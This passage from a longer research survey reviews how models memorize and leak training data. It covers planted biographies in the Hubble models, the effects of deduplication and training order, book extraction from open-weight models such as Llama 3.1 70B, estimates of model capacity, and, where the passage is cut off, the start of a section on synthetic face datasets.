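Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses all of these settings. Developers who build on a model they did not train can apply the fixes without retraining it, but an attacker can also remove the fixes and try each caption at many guidance scales and random starts. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* accounts for the choice of scale by counting a training image as reproduced if any scale from 1 to 7 produces it. Because the stored images remain in the weights, testing an open-weight model only at its default scale could underestimate what an attacker can extract.

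## Language models trained with planted personal data

Researchers who study released models usually have to estimate how often a model trained on a given item. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted invented biographies and other texts in the training data of language models a known number of times, and trained matching models without them. Their experiments provide the cleanest evidence available on how repetition, model size and the amount of training data affect leakage from language models.

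### The planted text

The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion weights), two amounts of English web text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text (one with the planted items and one without). The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one. All eight models use a design close to Meta's Llama 3.

The team assigned each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In ordinary web data, text that occurs often may also be simpler than rare text, so it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. Random assignment removes this problem, and the items with zero copies provide a baseline. The team also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted items, to keep the counts accurate. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016%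 of the larger one, and it did not make the models worse on general tests.

The items included book passages, test questions, court records and chats. The biographies describe fictional people and follow a template. Each gives a name and seven details: nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a random 32-character identifier. One describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix in 1968.

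### Copies and model size

One test was a simple form of membership inference, based on how well the model predicts each text. The score is the chance that a random planted biography looks more familiar to the model than a random biography it never trained on. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the scores for models trained on the larger corpus:

| Copies of the biography | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
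|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model with 16 copies scored almost as high as the smaller one with 64. This attack detected hardly any trace of a single copy, though a stronger attack, such as the one Hayes and colleagues built from 128 reference models, might find more.

The team also tried to recover individual details. When a biography had 16 copies in the smaller corpus and the prompt contained most of its text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that corpus gave the missing detail almost every time. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. The name-only test is closer to what a stranger could do, and an attacker who already has the rest of a record learns only one new fact. But each test used a fixed form of prompt, so an attacker who tried many forms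 could do better.

Models can also leak facts that never appear in their training data. The people who wrote the planted chats were playing assigned characters, but the character descriptions were not in the training data. Given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus picked the right username 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times in the training data, compared with 10% for guessing. It did little better than chance when given a username and asked to pick the description.

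A network's size and its number of layers both affect how much it memorizes. Among models with about 1.2 billion weights each, a version with 32 layers memorized slightly more than one with 16, and a version with 8 layers memorized less.

### The same password in two corpora

The central result is that models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion, on nearly every test, when the number of planted copies was the same. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

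They illustrate it with a password that occurs once. Each update to a Hubble model's weights uses about 2 million tokens, so a larger corpus means more updates:

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the password | 1 | 1 |
| Updates during training | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Average number of updates after the password | 24,000 | 119,000 |
| Copies needed to match one copy in the smaller corpus | 1 | 5 |

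Every later update adjusts the weights to fit other text, which can weaken what the model stored about the password. With the larger corpus, about five times as many updates follow the password, so the finished model usually retains less of it.

The team planted no passwords, and the closest equivalent is the random identifier in each biography. For a single copy, the practical difference is probably small, because the membership test barely detected single copies anyway. The result also doesn't prove that only relative frequency matters. A strict test would compare, for example, 4 copies in the smaller corpus with 20 in the larger one, but the nearest level the team planted was 16, which gives a relative frequency a fifth lower.

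Dilution also works only if the added text doesn't contain more copies of the same material. Wei and colleagues had removed other copies of the planted text from the web data, but a developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect five times as many copies of a widely copied document. The extra pages will also contain other people's details, so more people may be affected in total, as Dar and colleagues found with medical scans.

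Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the smaller corpus took 7,620 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours, so training it on the larger one would take roughly 38,000. Few developers would pay for that only to protect privacy, but more data also makes the model better. With the larger corpus, its accuracy on difficult school science questions rose from 45% to 52%. Commercial models are already trained on far more data than Hubble. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, where a password that appeared once would be 150 times rarer than in Hubble's smaller corpus.

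### Early, middle or late in training

An average of 24,000 updates came after the password, but the number varied widely because the password could appear anywhere from the first update to the last. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of position with six more models, each with 1 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. They put all the planted copies into one half or one quarter of training.

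When the copies of the planted texts came in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout training. In versions of the model saved during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were coming in, peaked once the last one had passed, and then declined. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

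*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* supports the warning about late data. It examined OLMo 2 13B, an open model with versions saved throughout training. Text that the model first encountered in the cooldown, the final phase of training, was significantly more extractable than earlier text, even though the model had trained on it fewer times. The developers then averaged the weights of several models, and text was often easier to extract from the averaged model than from any of the originals. The averaged model's prediction error suggested that extraction would be harder, so a developer who checked only the error would have missed the problem.

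In the master's thesis *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Leybzon (2024) gives different advice about the start of training. Leybzon tested 112 saved versions of an earlier model, OLMo 7B, on about 1.2 million passages from its training data, using prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens. The final model succeeded on 2.19% of the passages.

Among the passages that the final model could complete, the number already memorized rose quickly in the first fifth of training and slowly after that. Passages memorized early were also the most likely to stay memorized. Nearly half of those that the first trained version could complete remained memorized throughout the last 80% of training, compared with about 20% of passages memorized somewhat later. The thesis therefore advises against placing the most sensitive data at the very beginning or the very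 end of training. The published version, *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (Leybzon and Kervadec, 2024), tentatively recommends the middle.

Leybzon's finding conflicts with Hubble's advice to put sensitive data first in training. Hubble has better evidence here because Wei and colleagues controlled when the model trained on each text. Leybzon recorded when a model could first complete a passage, which isn't necessarily when it trained on that passage.

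The thesis's figures suggest that the difference matters. The first trained version had been through less than 1% of training. If the training order was random, it had been trained on only about 11,000 of the 1.2 million passages, yet it could complete 3,096. That would be a success rate of 28%, more than ten times that of the finished model. Many of these passages were probably stock text, such as software licences, that the model had learned from other documents. Such text would stay memorized wherever a developer placed a particular copy.

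The thesis is also weak evidence about memorization at the end of training. Leybzon selected passages that the final version could complete, which made that version appear to have memorized 4,177 more passages than the one before it. Selecting passages at the three-quarter mark of training produced a similar jump at that point. The evidence against placing sensitive data last therefore comes from Hubble and the study of OLMo 2.

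Placing personal data early in training may protect it less in larger models. Hubble's timing tests used only its smaller model size, and *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models memorize faster and forget less. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) found that recency alone doesn't determine what a model memorizes. Its models went through the data several times and memorized different parts of it in separate bursts, which the researchers attribute to patterns in the text.

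A developer also has to find sensitive text before scheduling it, and could usually remove it instead. Scheduling is therefore most useful for text the developer wants to keep, such as patient notes for a medical model.

### Removing repeated text

Deduplication reduces how often a text appears in the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. They also found that language models copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from their training data.

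The team built two tools, one of which drops documents that are near-duplicates of others. The other finds repeated passages in documents that otherwise differ and removes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorized text about a tenth as often. They also reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps, which can offset the compute used for deduplication.

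Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, help explain why the effect was so large. They found that models generate a text that appears 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a text that appears once. At that rate, removing nine of the ten copies would reduce how often the model generates the text by 99.9%, compared with 90% if the relationship were proportional. Existing attacks were barely better than chance at detecting training text that had no duplicates, which agrees with Hubble's results for single copies.

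Deduplication has helped other models less. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared Pythia models trained on the Pile with Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of it. The deduplicated models memorized only slightly less. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original data memorized 1.62% of its training passages. The difference may have been small because the deduplicated models went through their data one and a half times, which put back some of the repetition.

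The two studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues counted copied passages in text the models generated freely, where heavily repeated passages are likely to dominate. The Pythia study measured the share of all training passages that the models had memorized, and deduplication can do little to reduce memorization of passages that had no copies.

Carlini and colleagues tested the models from the 2021 study and found that deduplication helped with passages that had occurred up to about 100 times in the original data, but not with those that had occurred more often. They suspect that deduplication tools miss some copies because no single definition of a duplicate covers every case.

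### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

Small changes are enough to hide a copy from these tools. Changing one token in every 20 of a 100-token passage leaves no unchanged run of 50 tokens, so a program that searches for repeated 50-token strings will miss it. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested whether such copies still lead to memorization. They planted sequences in a model's training data and ran a membership test scored on the same scale as the one for Hubble's biographies. The score fell only from 0.90 with exact copies to 0.87 when they replaced four tokens in each copy.

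The model can evidently combine what slightly different copies have in common. According to *Merlin* (2026), which summarises this research, a near-duplicate adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. By that estimate, ten slightly different versions of a contact page would expose its contents about as much as eight identical ones.

Wei and colleagues also tested paraphrases in place of the repeated biographies. They had another language model write a new version for every planned copy, checked that each version still contained all the person's details, and trained new models on 100 billion tokens. For an attacker who had the rest of the biography and a list of candidate answers, accuracy against the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 100% with identical copies to 89% with paraphrases.

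When the attacker knew only the name, paraphrases leaked more than identical copies, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model and biographies with many copies. The model seems to learn the facts about a person from varied wording, but only a particular string of words from identical copies. Somepalli and colleagues found that varied captions reduce copying of images, but varied descriptions of a person can make their details easier to retrieve. Someone who appears on many differently worded pages could therefore be at risk even if no page has a duplicate. The effect may depend on model size, because the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not write out the details itself.

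### Removing people's details

Developers can also remove personal details from training data, either with automatic filters or when people ask, but this changes the risk to the people whose details remain. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues studied this effect in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). They fine-tuned language models, mainly GPT-2 XL, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, each only once. To test a model, they gave it 25,000 short prompts taken from unrelated web pages and searched the output for the addresses.

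The researchers first removed every address that the model had revealed, trained again from the same starting point, and repeated the test. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but the new model revealed others that the first had not. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check that this wasn't chance variation between training runs, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data. These revealed fewer different addresses than the models trained after a removal.

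The newly exposed addresses were already more predictable to the original model than addresses that no model ever revealed. Suppose a prompt leads the model to write "john.", and the data contains a John McCarthy and a John Williams. Under greedy decoding, the model might always give McCarthy's address. If McCarthy has his data removed, Williams's address may become the most probable continuation. Borkar and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their results. If it is correct, the original model had partly memorized both addresses, though the test revealed only one.

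Adding people's data to a training set can also make other people's data easier to extract. The researchers trained ten models on increasing shares of the same pool of addresses, from 10% to 100%, and this time sampled each token from the 40 most likely. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the pool and 283 from the model trained on all of it. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger set, the addresses in both sets were easier to extract from the model trained on the larger one, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

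Both adding and removing people can expose others, but the experiment with ten models shows that halving the full pool would reduce the number of extracted addresses by 80% and make most groups of remaining people safer. A few individuals can still become newly exposed, so after removing data, a developer should test the model again and not only confirm that the removed details are gone.

Later training can also expose details from earlier training. Sometimes the researchers could not extract an address soon after the model had trained on it, but could after further training on other people's addresses. Up to a third of the memorization they observed was of this kind. Addresses that could no longer be extracted sometimes became extractable again in the same way, so a record that seems to be gone by the end of a model's main training could resurface after fine-tuning.

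Shared names appear to be the main trigger. The team identified 177 cases in which an address had become extractable later, then removed text with matching names from the data for that stage and retrained, after which only 10 of the addresses were still extractable. Part of that drop may have come from changing the data at all, because in a separate test that used random replacement data, four addresses became extractable in only 36% of trials.

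These experiments covered only email addresses and fine-tuning. In Hubble's main training, different kinds of planted text hardly affected one another. Wei and colleagues trained models with only the private material, only the book passages and similar text, or only the test questions, and each memorized its planted text about as well as a model trained with all three. These kinds of text are very different, though, so the result doesn't rule out effects between planted data about people with similar names.

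### Which details leak most

In ordinary web data, contact details stand out for their memorization rate. Leybzon used a language model to sort passages from OLMo's training data by type, then compared a random sample with the passages OLMo had memorized by the end of training. Because OLMo had memorized 2.19% of all passages, each type's share of the two groups can be used to estimate how often passages of that type were memorized.

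| Type of text | Share of random passages | Share of memorized passages | Estimated memorization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and copyright notices | 1.38% | 6.95% | 11% |
| Contact details | 0.48% | 1.59% | 7% |
| Promotional text | 32.68% | 51.91% | 3.5% |
| Named individuals, outside news | 10.59% | 2.58% | 0.5% |
| US and international news | 7.15% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The estimates are rough because the automatic sorting made mistakes. Still, contact details were about three times as common among memorized passages as in the random sample, and they were more likely to stay memorized throughout training. Passages about named people were rarely memorized, but the ones that were memorized also tended to stay that way.

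Leybzon noticed that many of the persistent passages, especially those with contact details, follow a template. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Arnold estimated how structurally complex passages from the Pile were. A standard website policy, for example, scored as simple and a travel description as complex. Arnold then tested whether GPT-Neo models could complete the passages. The models memorized simple passages more often than complex ones when there were fewer than ten copies, but complexity made almost no difference when there were more than 100. A phone number in a standard page footer may therefore be at more risk than one in an unusual letter when both occur only a few times.

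Hubble allows a fairer comparison between types of personal detail because every biography includes the same types. Email addresses were the easiest to recover across different prompts. For biographies with many copies in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus picked the right address from 15 similar ones 86% of the time. The model may have guessed some of these, since an address such as Dora Sloan's contains her first name. Models that had never trained on the biographies could also sometimes infer a person's nationality from their name.

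Given only a person's name and nationality, the models chose the right occupation from a list less than half the time, even when they identified most other details almost perfectly. The random identifier can't be guessed, so a correct answer is clear evidence of memorization. The models could reproduce the identifier when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but not when it contained only the name. They tended to continue the shorter prompt with a generic sentence, so a test that used only names would have missed identifiers that the models had memorized.

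## Open language models tested on the same books

Hubble's largest models have 8 billion weights, but many open-weight models are far bigger. Repeating the experiment at 70 billion weights would cost much more, so the evidence about larger models comes from released ones, which differ in training data and length of training as well as size.

### Six families tested on their own training data

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models, with 160 million to 32 billion weights, from six families whose training data is public. Five families were trained on mixed text and the sixth, StarCoder, only on computer code. The researchers divided each family's data into categories, such as web pages or legal documents, and took 300,000 passages from each. They gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether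 greedy decoding produced the next 32.

Within each family, larger models completed more passages. Pythia's smallest model completed 2,278 and its largest, with 12 billion weights, completed 10,647. The last step, from 6.9 to 12 billion weights, added only 1%.

Model size mattered more for ordinary web pages than for code. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, the number of completed code passages rose fourfold, from 2,082 to 8,380, while the number of completed web passages rose 28-fold, from 51 to 1,427. Personal details are more likely to appear on web pages than in code, so a total dominated by code may understate how much size matters for privacy.

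The differences between families were larger still. StarCoder completed nearly 10% of its passages, up to 100 times the rate for OLMo1, the lowest of the six. But each family had a different test. StarCoder's passages were all code, while OLMo1's were mostly prose. Code is full of standard headers and other predictable text, and the test included no unseen code as a baseline.

The published counts allow a fairer comparison. These are approximate rates for the models with about 7 billion weights, assuming that every category supplied its full 300,000 passages:

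| Model | All passages completed | Code passages completed |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 7B | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| OLMo2 7B | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| OLMo3 7B | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.21% | 2.8% |
| OLMo1 7B | 0.20% | 1.3% |

At this size, StarCoder's rate is 42 times OLMo1's across all passages but only about 6 times on code. Pythia completed a much smaller share of all passages than OLMo3 but a larger share of the code. Even the code rates in the second column aren't directly comparable, because each family's code came from a different collection.

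Chen and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to the size of the training data. OLMo3, for example, trained on more text than OLMo2 and completed a smaller share of its passages. This is consistent with the dilution that Hubble found, but the two generations also differ in other ways, and the team did not train models to test this explanation.

### The same 200 books

In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models the same text from 200 books in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They picked half the books at random and chose the other half to include bestsellers, obscure academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta.

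For each book, the program took a window of 100 tokens, split it into the usual 50-token prefix and suffix, and calculated the suffix's probability given the prefix. It then moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 1%, a suffix that just meets the threshold would take about 100 attempts, on average, to generate from its prefix.

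Three models known to have trained on Books3 gave very different results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% threshold | *Harry Potter*, 50% threshold | *Sandman Slim*, 1% threshold | *Sandman Slim*, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

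At the 1% threshold, Llama 3.1's coverage of *Harry Potter* is more than 200 times Pythia's. Their coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, is almost equal, and Pythia's is higher at the 50% threshold. All three models trained on both books, so having a book in the training data was not enough for a model to memorize it. A test on *Sandman Slim* alone would have shown hardly any difference between the models.

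### Large and small models of one generation

Pythia 12B is smaller than the two Llama models, but it also comes from a different developer and trained on less text. Comparing two sizes of Llama 3.1 isolates the effect of size better, because Meta built both as part of the same generation. At the study's standard threshold of 0.1%, they had the following coverage:

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
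|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 96.3% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.6% | 76.1% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 88.8% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 56.9% | 84.2% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The larger model has about nine times as many weights, but its coverage is 37 times as high for *Harry Potter* and about 125 times as high for *Ulysses*. It is only 1.5 times as high for *Pride and Prejudice*, and the difference for *Sandman Slim* is negligible.

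Similarly, Hubble's larger and smaller models barely differed when a biography appeared once or 256 times in the training data, but differed clearly when it appeared 16 times. *Sandman Slim* may be too rare in the training data for either Llama model to memorize, and *Pride and Prejudice* may be common enough for even the smaller one to memorize much of it. If so, model size would matter most for books that appear a moderate number of times. Nobody outside Meta can check this, because Meta has not published how many copies of each book it trained on.

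The smaller model might have memorized more than the short prompts revealed, so Cooper and colleagues also tried prefixes of up to 800 tokens on a few books. For the larger model, this raised coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from 12.5% to nearly 80%. Longer prefixes also extracted more of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* from the smaller model, but they still failed to extract most of the book.

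### Five models of about 70 billion weights

Models of nearly equal size can still differ widely. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. These are the results for that book and four others, again at the 0.1% threshold:

| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
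| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 58.2% |
| *On Liberty* | 73.1% | 49.7% | 90.8% | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| *Windfall* | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The ranking depends on the book. Qwen has higher coverage than Llama 1 for *Harry Potter* but lower coverage for *The Alchemist*. It has memorized most of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and almost none of *Ulysses*.

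The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not said whether they used Books3. A low score could mean that the model trained on the book without memorizing it, or that it trained only on quotations from the book in other sources. Qwen's 58.2% for *Harry Potter* suggests that it trained on the whole novel, but its 5.8% for *The Alchemist* fits either explanation. The comparison shows that models of the same size can leak very different amounts, but not whether the cause is the choice of books or how the developers trained on them.

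### A model that skipped copyrighted books

Cooper and colleagues used Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, to check that their test did not mistake good guessing for memorization. Microsoft trained Phi 4 mainly on synthetic text and left out whole copyrighted books, though it used some public-domain material. Even with 800-token prefixes, the researchers could extract only four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which held famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

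Phi 4 also gives an idea of what a developer gains by leaving books out of the training data. Llama 2 13B is close to it in size but did train on Books3. Its coverage of *1984* was 22.5%, against 5.1% for Phi 4, and its coverage of *The Alchemist* was 2.9%, against 1.0%. Phi 4 had slightly higher coverage of *Frankenstein*, a public-domain novel, at 21.9% against 19.6%. These results would fit if the choice of data were responsible, but the evidence is rough because Phi 4 also had much lower coverage than Llama 2 13B of *Pride and Prejudice*, another public-domain novel, and the two models differ in almost everything besides size.

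Leaving a book out of the training data doesn't remove passages that other people have quoted. Similarly, if a person's details appear on several websites, a developer who removes one page may leave the same phone number on another.

### How an average can hide a memorized book

Cooper and colleagues also measured the average extraction rate for Books3 as a whole. They drew 4,000 books at random, took ten passages from each, and did this three times. For Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6% of the passages reached the 0.1% threshold.

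A given book has about a 2% chance of being in a sample of 4,000. If *1984* is in the sample, it supplies ten of the 40,000 passages, so memorizing the whole novel adds only 0.025 percentage points to the average. An average of 0.6% could mean that the model has memorized one book in 170 completely and nothing else, or that it has memorized a copyright notice from every book. The results for individual books show a mixture, with coverage below 2% for most of the 200 but above 50% for more than a dozen.

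Coverage is also a more generous measure than the average rate. The windows overlap so much that each character falls inside about 20 suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them reaches the threshold, whereas a passage in the random sample is tested only once. The two figures can therefore differ even for the same book, and coverage is closer to what a persistent attacker could extract.

### Why newer Llama models memorize more

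The largest Llama models in the study are similar in size, with 65 to 70 billion weights, but the later ones have generally memorized more. Coverage of *Harry Potter* was 34.8% for Llama 1 65B, 36.4% for Llama 2 70B, 93.7% for Llama 3 70B and 96.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the increase came between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Cooper and colleagues don't know the cause.

More training text alone is a poor explanation for Llama 3's greater memorization. Meta trained Llama 1 65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so the big jump in tokens does coincide with the big jump in memorization. But in Hubble, models trained on five times as much text memorized less when the number of copies stayed the same. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 72B on up to 18 trillion tokens, and it has lower coverage than Llama 3.1 70B for all five books in the table above. Qwen also predicts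 text better on average, so Llama 3.1's memorization is not simply a result of being a better model.

Meta may have repeated the books more often when it trained Llama 3, which would increase memorization much as extra copies do. It went through the book data about twice for Llama 1 and has not published a comparable figure for Llama 3. However, more passes should also have made other books easier to extract. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* hardly changed, and coverage of *Windfall* fell from 3.3% to 1.2%. Extra passes could still be part of the explanation if they pushed only the already common books over some threshold.

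Popular books are the most memorized, and they are also the most likely to appear in other collections and on websites, so a model may train on several copies. There is direct evidence that Llama 3.1 70B learned from more than one copy of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues started the model with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a decoding method that follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. Their program fed the model's output back to it and added a chapter heading whenever the model signalled an ending. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel.

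The model's output differs from the Books3 file in only a few places. For example, the file has British spellings such as "Mummy" where the model wrote the American version. The file also has a sentence about Sirius Black's motorcycle as the publisher revised it in 2004, while the model produced the earlier wording. At least part of what the model memorized must therefore have come from another copy.

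This doesn't show how many copies there were, or whether Llama 3.1 trained on more than Llama 1. Cooper and colleagues doubt that fairly few duplicates could explain the whole pattern. Hubble gives another reason for doubt, because if the number of copies had merely grown in step with the rest of the training data, each book's share would have stayed the same and memorization should have changed little.

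Researchers who studied OLMo 2 found that text from the last phase of training was easier to extract. If Meta used popular books in that phase for Llama 3 but not for earlier models, memorization would have increased even without extra copies of the books in the training data. The book results can't test this because they come only from finished models.

No one has run a controlled test of any of these four explanations at this scale. That would require training a 70-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the number of copies, the number of passes or the position of the books.

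### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much information a language model can hold. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The researchers measured memorization as the amount by which a trained model shortens the description of its data:

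memorized bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it

Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely tokens takes 10 bits. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If p is 50%, that is 1 bit, so the model has stored the other 9. The team added up these stored bits over the whole dataset, then trained on larger and larger datasets. The total rose at first, then levelled off at the model's capacity.

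For a model with 6.9 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits. Across models of different shapes, the average was 3.5 bits per weight when each weight was stored in 16 bits, and 3.8 when it was stored in 32. The team's overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per weight.

Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per weight for its own models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts. The number evidently depends on the type of model and what it has to store. Applying any of these figures to a model with billions of weights is a large extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity on random data with models of under 7 million weights.

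Even so, the estimate shows that a large model can't store most of its training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training data of Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model at around 7 terabytes, almost 2,000 times as much. When they trained small models on ordinary text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, the models memorized less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. The researchers predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for membership inference to work reliably on a typical text.

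However, the limit doesn't protect any particular text. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits as a plain text file. By the same estimate, an 8-billion-weight model would have room for more than 13,000 books of that length, so lack of space for this one book can't explain why coverage of *Gatsby* was only 12.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. All the training data shares the model's capacity, and repetition probably helps determine which texts the model memorizes.

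Personal details need even less space. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information, which nine or ten weights can hold. A smaller model will probably memorize less text in total, but it may still have room for someone's phone number.

### Books as a substitute for personal data

Researchers use books here as a stand-in for personal data because they can obtain the full text, often know that a model trained on it, and can publish the results without exposing anyone. The findings that probably carry over best to personal data are that larger models leak more and that text that appears in many places is at greater risk than text that appears in one.

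Most people's details have few copies online, so in this respect people are more like an obscure book than *Harry Potter*. That suggests a low risk for any one person, but a low rate is less reassuring for people than for books. An author loses little if a model reproduces 0.4% of a novel, whereas a model that reproduces the details of 0.4% of the people in a database may expose everything those people's records were supposed to protect.

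The extractable part of little-known books can also raise privacy concerns. Cooper and colleagues found that it often consists of copyright notices, lists of page numbers, publishers' addresses and author biographies. Addresses and biographies are short, follow a standard form and appear in many places, like the contact details that Leybzon found OLMo memorized unusually often.

The prompts also differ. Anyone with a copy of a novel can supply the 50 tokens before a passage, but a stranger who wants someone's address usually doesn't have the text that precedes it in the training data. This makes extraction harder, but the stranger doesn't need an exact copy. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, it copied nothing they could identify from the rest of the book, but it did name the main character, James Stark, and another character, Mason Faim.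 A test for exact wording would miss this kind of leak, which could be the one that matters for a real person.

The few direct measurements on personal data disagree. In their comparison of six families, Chen and colleagues tested Pythia on several categories of text, including email from the Enron corpus. The models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion weights completed 7, 26 and 27 Enron passages. If the category had its full 300,000 passages, the rate for the 2.8-billion-weight model was below 0.01%. Hayes and colleagues, who also used greedy decoding, extracted 1.3% of their own 10,000 Enron passages from the same model. Chen and colleagues used shorter prompts, which would lower their rate, but also required shorter completions, which would raise it. Most of the 150-fold difference therefore probably comes from which emails, and which parts of them, each team tested.

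## Synthetic face datasets built from the same photographs

Synthetic face datasets are collections of artificial faces for training face recognition software. Identity leakage is a particular concern for them because developers make them largely to avoid using real people's photographs. Several come from generators trained on the same real photographs, yet they differ widely in how closely their artificial faces resemble the people in those photographs.

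### Why developers make artificial faces

Face recognition software learns from many labelled pictures of many people. Developers have mostly taken these from the web without asking the people in them, according to *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 synthetic datasets. The three real collections relevant here are CASIA-WebFace, with 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people from the film site IMDb; WebFace4M, with about 4 million photographs of celebrities from Google's image search; and FFHQ, with 70,000 photographs that their owners had put on Flickr under permissive licences. European and Illinois law treat facial data as protected biometric information, and the creators of many of the best-known collections no longer distribute them.

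A typical synthetic dataset replaces such a collection with half a million pictures of 10,000 invented people. Recognition software trained on CASIA-WebFace averages 94.7% accuracy on five standard tests. Training on the best synthetic dataset of similar size gives 94.1%, and training on a larger version gives 95.7%.

### What determines whose face appears

Face recognition software (a recogniser) converts each picture into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called an encoding. It is trained to give similar encodings to pictures of the same person. To compare two pictures, it computes the cosine similarity of their encodings, which ranges from −1 to 1, and treats the pictures as showing the same person if the score exceeds a threshold.

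To train a recogniser, a synthetic dataset needs many different pictures of each invented person. The generator's conditioning therefore has to fix the identity while the pose and lighting vary. Developers do this in several ways:

- The generators behind IDNet and SFace2 take a label. During training, each label stood for one real person in CASIA-WebFace.
- DCFace combines two pictures. One, itself artificial, supplies the identity, and a real photograph from CASIA-WebFace supplies the pose, lighting and other aspects of style.
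- CemiFace takes the encoding of one face photograph, along with a number that sets how closely the new pictures should resemble it.
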